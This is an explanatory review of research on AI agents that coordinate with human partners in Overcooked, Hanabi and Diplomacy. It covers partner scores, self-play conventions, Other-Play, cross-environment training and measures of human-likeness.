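# Playing with human partners as a test of human-compatible agents

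## The games, the agents and the partner score

Human–AI coordination research studies how well software agents work with people on a shared task. In the usual experiment, a researcher trains an agent to play a game, pairs it with real people it has not trained with, and records the points. The agent's average result with these people is its partner score. If the score is high, the researcher concludes that the agent is a good partner for people and often calls it "human-compatible".

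Overcooked and Hanabi are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward and so have no reason to deceive or obstruct each other. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, in which players gain from cooperating but also compete with each other.

### Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked as a research test. Two cooks move around a small grid and earn 20 points as a team for each soup they deliver. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for it to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of it. A game in the original study lasted 400 steps, and a score of 200 meant the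 team had delivered ten soups.

The layout of each kitchen determines how the cooks need to cooperate. In Cramped Room, they mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, they share a loop and should move around it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone, and in Counter Circuit, cooks do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them the long way round. The game has become a standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted more than 700 papers that use it to study play with unfamiliar partners.

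*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, as a benchmark for AI. The team tries to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. It scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives.

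Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. So good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate uses a hint token to point out a single red card, the holder may infer that the card is ready to play, because otherwise the hint would have been wasted. This reading is a convention, one of several possible ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it.

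Diplomacy is larger and more competitive. Seven players, each running a European power of the early twentieth century, contest 34 supply centers on a map of 75 provinces. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, convoy an army over water, or support another unit. Players can also support a rival's units, which is one of the main ways they cooperate. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk or send messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how they instead use orders as signals, proposing an alliance by offering support or declaring war by taking a threatening position. A player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Experienced players often join forces against the leader to prevent that, and the game ends in a draw.

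To divide up a draw, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used sum-of-squares scoring. If player $i$ holds $C_i$ centers, that player's score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centers. The squares of these numbers are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so the scores are about 66%, 23% and 11%. Dividing the draw in proportion to centers would give 50%, 29% and 21%, so squaring favours whoever is ahead. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. In Overcooked, a high score for the agent is by definition a high score for its human partner. In Diplomacy, every point the agent gains comes from another player, so an agent can do well by being a good ally, a good opponent, or some mixture of the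 two.

### Policies and how researchers train them

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation a player might face, given what the player has seen so far. An agent in these experiments is a policy, sometimes combined with a search procedure that looks a move ahead. In principle a person has a policy too, but nobody can write it down.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. During training, one learning system controls every player and adjusts its policy to raise the reward. This method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, it tends to produce teams with conventions that a newcomer does not know.

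Behavior cloning trains a policy on recorded human games to predict what the person did next in each situation, which is a classification problem. Carroll and colleagues used roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. A clone usually plays worse than the people it copies, partly because its small mistakes lead it into positions that the recordings hardly cover. Bakhtin and colleagues report this weaker play in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

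A best response is the policy that gets the most reward with a given fixed partner. Carroll and colleagues approximated one by freezing a clone, treating its moves as part of the kitchen, and training an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). The trained agent need not behave like the clone. If the clone always heads for the onions, the best response may be to keep fetching dishes.

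A human proxy is a trained model that stands in for a person when researchers test agents. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two, cloned one half to make a training partner, and cloned the other half to make the proxy. Testing with the training partner itself would have rewarded the agent for learning that clone's quirks. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built Hanabi proxies from more than 147,000 games on the website hanab.live. Cloning alone was too brittle, and the clones scored zero in about 71% of three-player games with copies of themselves. The team trained them further for reward, with a penalty for departing from the cloned play (human-regularized training), and the share of zeros fell below 1%. Outside researchers can test an agent with these proxies over the internet but cannot download them, which prevents them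 from training agents against the proxies.

### Writing down the partner score

Let $S(\pi, \rho)$ stand for the expected return when policy $\pi$ plays with policy $\rho$. This is the total reward over a game, averaged over the luck of the deck and any random choices that the players make. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$S(\pi, \rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

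where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions, $R$ is the reward they share, and $H$ is the last step. The partner score averages this quantity over a population of people $\mathcal{P}$:

$$S_{\text{human}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[S(\pi, h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the policy of one person. An experimenter estimates the average by recruiting some people, having each of them play with the agent, and taking the mean. For Diplomacy the formula needs six human policies instead of one, and the reward is the agent's own share of the draw or win. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) has nearly the same training goal, except that rewards count for a little less the later they arrive. It also tests the agent on a separate population from the one it trains with, which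 a partner score requires.

Two other scores use the same function $S$ with different partners. Cross-play tests an agent with agents it never trained with, usually ones from separate training runs of the same method. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports all three scores for one Hanabi bot trained by self-play.

| Score | Partner | Formula | Hanabi bot, out of 25 |
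|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | a copy of the agent | $S(\pi, \pi)$ | 23.99 |
| Cross-play | an agent from a separate run of the same method | average of $S(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ for $i \neq j$ | 20.99 |
| Partner score | a person | $S_{\text{human}}(\pi)$ | 9.15 |

The people in this test were 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the bot, and in 85% of the games the team lost all three lives. Hu and colleagues let these teams keep the points they had already made, while the published rules give them zero. Either method gives a legitimate partner score, but under the published rules only three of the 20 games could have scored, so the average could not have been above 3.75.

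The formula also leaves open how long an episode lasts and how scores are scaled. Zhang and colleagues gave each person 200 steps in the kitchen, half the original length, so their raw points are not directly comparable to those of Carroll and colleagues. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores from tests with 40 people as a fraction of what a self-play baseline earns on each layout. This makes layouts comparable, but every score then depends on that baseline.

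An agent has a separate partner score with each group of people it plays with, such as those recruited from crowd work sites, board game clubs or Diplomacy mailing lists. The formula also treats a person as a fixed policy, but people change how they play. Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, so their results partly measured people's adjustment to the agent.

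### Unfamiliar partners of two kinds

Researchers describe play with strangers under two names, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. The difference lies in where the stranger comes from.

In zero-shot coordination, the partners have trained independently by the same method, so cross-play is the natural test. Hu and colleagues introduced the problem by imagining several designers who must each build an agent without agreeing on a strategy beforehand, like firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. They asked which training method all the designers should adopt. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) spells out the assumption in the early work that the designers can agree on a learning algorithm, but not on labels for actions and observations. They cannot, for instance, arrange that "red" will mean "play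 your newest card".

In ad hoc teamwork, teammates can come from anywhere and need not share a method. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination. The agent may get some chance to learn about its teammates. Bard and colleagues recommended showing a Hanabi agent ten games that its future teammates had played among themselves, then testing it in one game with them.

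An agent can score well in cross-play and poorly with other kinds of partner. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested agents trained by other-play, Hu and colleagues' method of shuffling the card colours during training so that partners cannot build a code on any particular colour. These agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play, but only 4.05 with a bot that preferred colour hints to number hints and 8.55 with a clone of human players.

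Playing with people is a case of ad hoc teamwork because people are not produced by a training method, and Dizdarević and colleagues classify it that way. But usage has loosened, and Zhang and colleagues, like many who work on Overcooked, use "zero-shot" for any first meeting with a new partner, including a person.

### What "human-compatible" means

Cooperative games usually have many good solutions, but players who follow different ones coordinate poorly. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) calls these solutions equilibria, meaning joint policies that are optimal or close to it. Reinforcement learning can converge on any of them, while people prefer a few that suit their abilities and common sense. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly write of "human-compatible equilibria", and Dizdarević and colleagues of human-compatible conventions. In these papers,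 a human-compatible agent is one that works well with people under the conventions they use. The term does not describe the agent's values or whether people enjoy its company.

The partner score depends on which people the agent is tested with. The players in the hanab.live games follow a written set of strategies called the H-group conventions, and an agent that fits them perfectly might confuse a family playing at home.

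The definition specifies a result but not its cause. Four Overcooked agents could each average 200 points with the same group of people for different reasons. One moves much as a person would, so its partners find it familiar. Another watches whether its partner goes for onions or dishes and does the other job. A third ignores its partner but repeats a routine so simple that anyone can fit in with it after a minute. The last is fast and cooks most of the soup itself while the person wanders about. A high partner score could therefore reflect human-likeness, adaptability, predictability or individual skill. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested that the AI's individual ability might explain the success of mixed teams of people and AI in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag.

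## Conventions, and why self-play agents do worse with people

Hu and colleagues tested a self-play Hanabi bot that scored far lower with people than with a copy of itself, although self-play training works very well in chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues attribute such failures to a difference between competitive and cooperative games.

### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $U(\pi, \rho)$ be the first player's expected result when policy $\pi$ plays against policy $\rho$. A minimax policy $\pi^*$ makes the worst case as good as it can be:

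$$\min_{\rho} U(\pi^*, \rho) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\rho} U(\pi, \rho) = v$$

By definition, then, $U(\pi^*, \rho) \geq v$ for every opponent $\rho$. An opponent who plays strangely or badly may raise the result above $v$ but cannot push it below $v$.

Self-play tends towards such a policy. Training does not always settle (two naive learners can keep cycling through strategies at rock-paper-scissors). When it does, neither copy can do better by changing its play alone, and in a two-player zero-sum game this makes each copy's policy a minimax policy. These policies are also interchangeable. If a player from one settled training run faces an opponent from another, the expected result is still $v$, even though the two never trained together.

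The guarantee holds only for two-player zero-sum games. Diplomacy has seven players, and DORA, a Diplomacy agent that learned by self-play alone, did badly when it played with agents that had learned from human games.

Common-payoff games have no such guaranteed minimum score. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small game trees, in which the agent moves left or right and then the person does. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the person's best reply. Going right guarantees at least 3 points, more than going left does, so the agent goes right. The person then picks the wrong reply, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, both players want the largest number. The left branch contains an 8, and the agent goes left because it assumes the person will help to reach it. The person picks the other option and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

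The agent mispredicts what the person will do. Suppose the person picks wrongly with probability $p$. Going left is then worth $8(1-p) + p = 8 - 7p$ points on average. If going right gave a certain 4 points, going left would be better only if $p$ were below $4/7$. A self-play agent in effect assumes that $p$ is zero, because it trains with a copy of itself that always picks correctly.

Planning for the worst case works well in chess but doesn't help here. In Forced Coordination, both cooks must work to score, so if the partner stands still, the score is zero whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, and comparing worst cases doesn't show which policies are better.

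Self-play training doesn't expose the problem either. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that in a competitive game each copy earns reward by finding weaknesses in the other, which keeps producing new situations to learn from. But in a cooperative game, once the two copies have a routine that works, neither gains anything by trying another.

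### The lever game

In the common-payoff tree, the team fails only if the person makes a mistake. A team can also fail when nobody does, and Hu and colleagues' lever game is the simplest example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. "Always pull lever 4" is a convention, and so is "always pull lever 7". Either works perfectly if both players follow it. Players who can't tell the levers apart can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten.

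Hu and colleagues then cut the payoff of one lever to 0.9 and left the other nine at 1. Self-play has no use for the cheaper lever. A pair of agents in training settles on one of the other nine and scores a perfect 1.0, and which of the nine it settles on is an accident of that training run. A second pair, in a separate run, does the same. When an agent from one run meets an agent from the other, the chance that they pull the same lever is

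$$9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{9}$$

so their expected score is 0.11. They fail eight times in nine, although each follows a policy that was optimal with its own partner.

Two people in a real room would probably do better than this, because levers have positions and colours, and people can guess which one the other person will see as the obvious choice. Economists call such a choice a focal point. The classic example is two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. Hu and colleagues exclude focal points by assuming that the players share no labels for the levers. This simplifies the problem but removes something people rely on to coordinate.

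In Hanabi, the possible meanings of a hint correspond to the levers. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable. Hu and colleagues found a pair in which one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" while the other took it to mean "play your second card". Both agents came from SAD (the Simplified Action Decoder), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents with different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, or 3.02 without the agent that paired worst. Bard and colleagues had seen much the same with earlier methods, where teams of agents from separate runs scored barely above zero.

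### Other-Play and its limits

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, keeps self-play but scrambles the partner. It uses the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. With $S$ for the expected score of two policies, as before, and $\phi$ for a symmetry drawn at random, the agent maximizes

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[S(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

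where $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy with its labels shuffled. In the lever game, the nine full-paying levers trade places at random, while the cheaper one stays put because its payoff marks it out. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy pulls the cheaper lever. The two players both pull it with probability $q^2$, and they match on one of the others with probability $(1-q)^2/9$, so

$$J_{\text{OP}} = 0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

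This is 0.11 at $q = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q = 1$. Separately trained Other-Play agents therefore all pick the one lever that ordinary self-play would never pick.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random reordering, so players gain nothing from a code such as "the fifth colour means discard". Hu and colleagues combined this with an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard.

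| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores hardly differ between these methods, so a designer who looked only at self-play could not have told them apart. Card prediction alone improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it pushes agents to act on the literal information in hints.

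The board game club members who played with the self-play bot also played with the best Other-Play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all three lives in 45% of games instead of 85%. Hu and colleagues used the same 20 decks for both bots, with a different person playing each time, and the Other-Play team scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three. In cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, the self-play bot had averaged 20.99, close to the Other-Play agents' average with each other. The Other-Play agents were ahead in cross-play too, but so slightly that the result barely predicted the gap of more than six points with people.

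Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Reordering the colours doesn't change that convention, and a new partner still wouldn't understand it. Other-Play can also have several best solutions. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers, see each other's choice, and pull again. If their first choices matched, "both stay" and "both switch" work equally well, and no relabelling of the levers turns one rule into the other. Treutlein and colleagues analyze a two-stage lever game of this kind and add a tie-breaking rule to Other-Play. The method also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance.

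Within those limits, Other-Play seems robust to differences in implementation. Researchers usually measure cross-play between runs of one program, although the original idea was that each designer would write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated separate designers by varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the network's starting weights. They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

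Plain self-play can also avoid arbitrary codes if researchers change one setting. The usual learning algorithm includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action spread out so that the agent continues to explore. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proved that a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy in an idealized version of the algorithm. In their small example, two players each choose one of three actions. They get 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and get 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles on the first or the second action and averages zero in cross-play, while self-play with a large bonus settles on the third. In Hanabi, a bonus several times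 smaller than the one needed in the small example gave nearly perfect cross-play, better than all earlier specialized methods. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make the runs agree also made the agents play very poorly.

### What happened in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in their five kitchens, first with human proxies and then with people. They compared three agents, one trained by self-play, one by population-based training and one as an approximate best response to a behavior clone. In their version of population-based training, three agents learn by playing with one another, and an altered copy of the best regularly replaces the worst. The simulated tests also included the clone itself as a fourth agent. Agents trained with the clone from the start tended to let it do the work, so in most kitchens Carroll and colleagues began with self-play and introduced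 the clone gradually.

When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match the plain clone. The agent trained with the clone did much better, but still scored lower than one trained with the proxy itself. The gap between those two agents is roughly how much a perfect prediction of the partner would add to the score.

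In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning program that worked without any learning. At every step it computed a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks and made its own first move from that plan. It beat the learning agents when paired with itself but did very badly with the proxy, partly because its plans assumed a quick, efficient partner and the proxy was slow. When the planner was given the proxy's actual policy as its forecast, its score recovered. When it was given the training clone's policy, which was slightly wrong as a forecast, the two cooks often got stuck in loops, and the result could be worse than with no forecast.

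For the human trial, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one of the three trained agents, in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant against self-play ($p = .01$) and population-based training ($p < .01$). In some kitchens it outscored pairs of people.

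The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents, which the proxies could not do. Another possible reason is that the researchers improved the training settings after the human trial and reran only the simulations, so the two sets of results come from slightly different agents. They also dropped 41 of roughly 300 games from the main analysis, many of them games in which the participant mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = .06$). The trial supports the claim that a model of people helps, but only narrowly, and with 20 people per agent.

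Carroll and colleagues' observations of individual games fit the argument well, though they offer them as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to go one way round the loop for a given part of the job. People had no fixed direction, so the two cooks kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone stuck to the short route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

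### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Self-play agents may instead fail with people because they encounter unfamiliar situations. A self-play agent sees only the situations that two copies of itself get into, so it may freeze when a person leaves a plate on an odd counter, even though no convention is at stake. If so, the clone helped because its erratic play showed the agent more of the kitchen, and its resemblance to people didn't matter. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because their planner also failed with the proxy, even though it computes a fresh move in any position and so has no unfamiliar positions.

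Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen in the usual way, and another ten whose training games each began from a position that had come up when two different agents from that group were paired. The second group still learned only with copies of themselves, so they could not agree on conventions with each other.

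| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Self-play score, varied starts | Cross-play score, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations explains most of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a weak test of coordination. The figures for Forced Coordination support this almost completely. The support is weaker for Coordination Ring, where 71 points of the gap remain. In that kitchen, cooks most obviously have to agree on something arbitrary, which is the direction to walk.

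The figures for Asymmetric Advantages show no cross-play gap, yet this is where Carroll and colleagues saw the one-pot failure with people. The comparison is loose, because the two teams trained their agents separately and with different code. Still, self-play agents can evidently play as well with each other as with copies of themselves and still play badly with a person, so closing the cross-play gap is not enough to close the gap with people.

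### Self-play across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen. At the end of their paper, they suggested that a single agent that had to cook in arbitrary kitchens might be forced to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. They thought self-play might then recover most of the performance it had lost, which would weaken their claim.

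Jha and colleagues ran essentially that experiment. Their program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters onions, dishes, pots and serving counters around them, and sometimes turns the layout on its side. It can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. They trained one policy, playing both cooks, on these kitchens for three billion steps without ever showing it the five originals. They call the method cross-environment cooperation.

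Jha and colleagues use a toy game to explain why training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and score when they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed grid learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Agents from separate runs may learn different rules, and then collide or miss the squares when paired. If the squares and starting points change every game, no such rule works, and the agent has to watch where the other one is heading. A cross-environment agent, trained this way, earned 0.931 in cross-play on the fixed grid, which it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect responses.

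Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people on the crowd work site Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with all the agents in random order. The cross-environment agent had not trained in the kitchen used for the test, but it outscored agents trained there by ordinary self-play and by fictitious co-play, a method that trains an agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of learning.

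The cross-environment agents scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that adds random moves to a self-play partner and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. But participants rated the cross-environment agents as the best partners, and these agents bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that the two results are connected, because an agent that steps aside and goes along with a person's plan will lose points whenever the plan is poor.

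So Carroll and colleagues' guess was at least partly right. The claim that self-play agents do badly with people is too broad, and holds best for self-play in a single environment. It is harder to say how much of the loss the varied kitchens recovered, because the trial included no agent trained with a model of people and no pairs of people for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that agents still form conventions when they train across varied environments. In their foraging task, two agents must go to the same one of two goals, which amounts to a lever game on a grid. Cross-environment agents coped well when the goals moved to new places, but their scores dropped when they met partners from other training runs. With new places and new partners together, they earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a variety of partners. Conventions also differed between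 agents in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some cross-environment agents carrying an onion set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much eight such agents disagreed about what to do in the same situations, on a scale where zero means that they all behave alike. Disagreement averaged 0.299 over the five kitchens, against 0.309 for agents that had each trained in a single kitchen. Varying the layout seems to remove rules tied to a place ("use the top pot") but leave rules that make sense in any kitchen ("keep to the left").

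Their remedy was to train several cross-environment agents, freeze them, and train a new agent with all of them across many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried combining varied kitchens with randomized partners, but their cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with the help of an extra task in which the agent predicts the kitchen's next state. In a trial with 73 people, their agent scored higher than the original cross-environment agent and four methods that had trained in the test kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a more efficient way to create variety. It blocks off some states of a single kitchen during training, which creates a family of virtual kitchens, and the resulting agents also did well with people. None of these agents learned from human games. Neither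 Zhang and colleagues' trial nor Jha and colleagues' included an agent trained with a human model, so we can't tell from them whether variety can replace the benefit Carroll and colleagues got from their 16 or so recorded games per kitchen.

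## Whether a good partner has to act as people do

Zhang and colleagues' agent played well with people without having learned from human games. It may have learned on its own to play as people do, or it may play quite differently and still be a good partner for them. To find out which, researchers have to measure human-likeness separately from the partner score.

### Measuring human-likeness

An agent is human-like to the extent that its choices match those people make in the same situations. To measure this, researchers take recorded human games that the agent has not trained on. At each move, they give the agent the information the player had and compare its policy with what the player did. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of moves where the agent's most likely choice is the one the person made.

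Accuracy ignores how confident the agent was. Cross-entropy takes this into account. If the agent gave probability $p$ to the move that the person made, its loss on that move is $-\ln p$. The cross-entropy is the average loss over all $N$ recorded moves,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid \tau_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the person's move, $\tau_i$ is what that person had seen of the game so far, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. A lower loss means a closer match.

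Suppose a player can only play a card or discard it, and in ten such positions people played eight times and discarded twice. An agent that gives playing a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 when the person plays and 1.61 when the person discards, for an average of 0.50. An agent that gives playing a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 when the person plays and 4.61 when the person discards, for an average of 0.93. Both agents are 80% accurate, but the overconfident one does worse than an agent that gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose average loss is 0.69.

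In two-player Hanabi, a player can play or discard one of five cards, or hint one of five colours or five numbers, so there are at most 20 moves to choose from. An agent that gave all 20 the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so an agent with a higher loss predicts people's moves worse than guessing at random does.

Both measures treat the agent's own policy as its prediction of what people will do. An agent can also forecast people's actions without acting as they do. Zhang and colleagues' agent, for instance, forecast its human partners' next steps better than chance but chose its own steps to earn reward, not to match theirs.

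### From a good score to a human-like agent

An agent's good scores with human partners show that it is human-like only if an agent must act as people do to score that well.

The inference probably appeals because of a similar idea, which Kantack (2021) used as a design principle in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*. People play Hanabi well with each other, so an agent that plays like a person should play well with people. That would make human-likeness sufficient for a good score but not necessary, since an agent might do well in another way.

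The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, the Hanabi benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues, is relevant here because it gives both a score and a prediction loss for the same agents.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The benchmark's human proxies are based on games from hanab.live, including 101,096 two-player games in which people averaged 23.09 points out of 25. Dizdarević and colleagues set some games aside for testing and trained clones on the rest, using networks with a memory of the game so far. They tried many settings and kept the two best clones for each number of players as starting points for the human-regularized training.

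The two-player clones averaged about 19 points with copies of themselves and scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The finished proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points and scored zero in at most 0.1% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the extra training had made the proxies less human-like. The proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in 858 two-player games they had never seen, compared with about 67% for the clones, and their loss rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. In 95% of positions, the person's actual move was among the proxy's four most likely. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did when a token was available (45% and 48% of the time, compared with 47%), and they knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that the proxy had followed the H-group conventions on 88% of moves.

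The prediction test is the strongest of these checks, because a very different player could have the same average hint rate and a single game is a small sample. The three-player proxies are less convincing, since they predicted only 43% and 44% of people's moves.

To enter the benchmark, a researcher registers an agent and gets one run of 1,000 games with the proxies for each number of players. Dizdarević and colleagues released only a small set of human games for training, to encourage methods that need little data. They also ran eight kinds of agent themselves. The table gives the two-player results for all but the language model, along with two reference rows for agents that used the full dataset. A game lost on three mistakes counts as zero.

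| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | about 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Human-regularized training | about 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Best response to the clone | about 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
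| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| *Reference:* human proxies | about 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |
| *Reference:* best response to a clone of the full dataset | about 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |

The agents' ranking by loss is almost unrelated to their ranking by score, with a rank correlation of about 0.17 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The clone has the lowest loss among the agents that kept to the data limit, but the lowest score of all the agents.

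No people played in this benchmark, so it can't strictly confirm the premise that any of these agents scores well with people. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check on the proxies would be games with human participants.

### Why the best predictor scores worst

The clone does well on the prediction loss, as expected, because behavior cloning minimizes it directly. But the loss is averaged over single moves, so a clone with a low loss can still score badly if three bad moves cancel out the rest of a game.

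A two-player game lasts about 65 moves, so each player makes about 33. If the partner never makes a mistake and the clone plays a wrong card on 2% of its turns, the clone will make three mistakes, and so score zero, in about 3% of games. If it plays a wrong card on 10% of its turns, it will score zero in about 65% of games. The extra errors affect fewer than one move in ten, so they may barely change the average loss, but they reduce the score to zero in most games. The benchmark's clone had a median score of zero, so it scored zero in at least half of its games.

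More data helps a great deal. The small clone predicted 46% of people's moves, while clones trained on the full dataset predicted about 67% and played far better. But even a clone trained on the full dataset can fail without steady partners. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. It had evidently learned the conventions, and the proxies kept the game in positions where it could use them.

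The test of human-likeness is weak because it gives the clone the history of a real human game at each move, so even after a wrong prediction, the next position is one that people reached. In a live game, the clone's own mistake determines the next position, and the clone may then do things that no person would do. A low loss therefore shows only that the clone acts as people do in positions from human games.

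If that is right, the clone's losses don't show that acting like a person isn't enough for a good score, because the clone had probably stopped acting like a person in the positions where it lost. The proxies are better evidence, since they predict people nearly as well as the full clones do, rarely collapse, and score well with each other.

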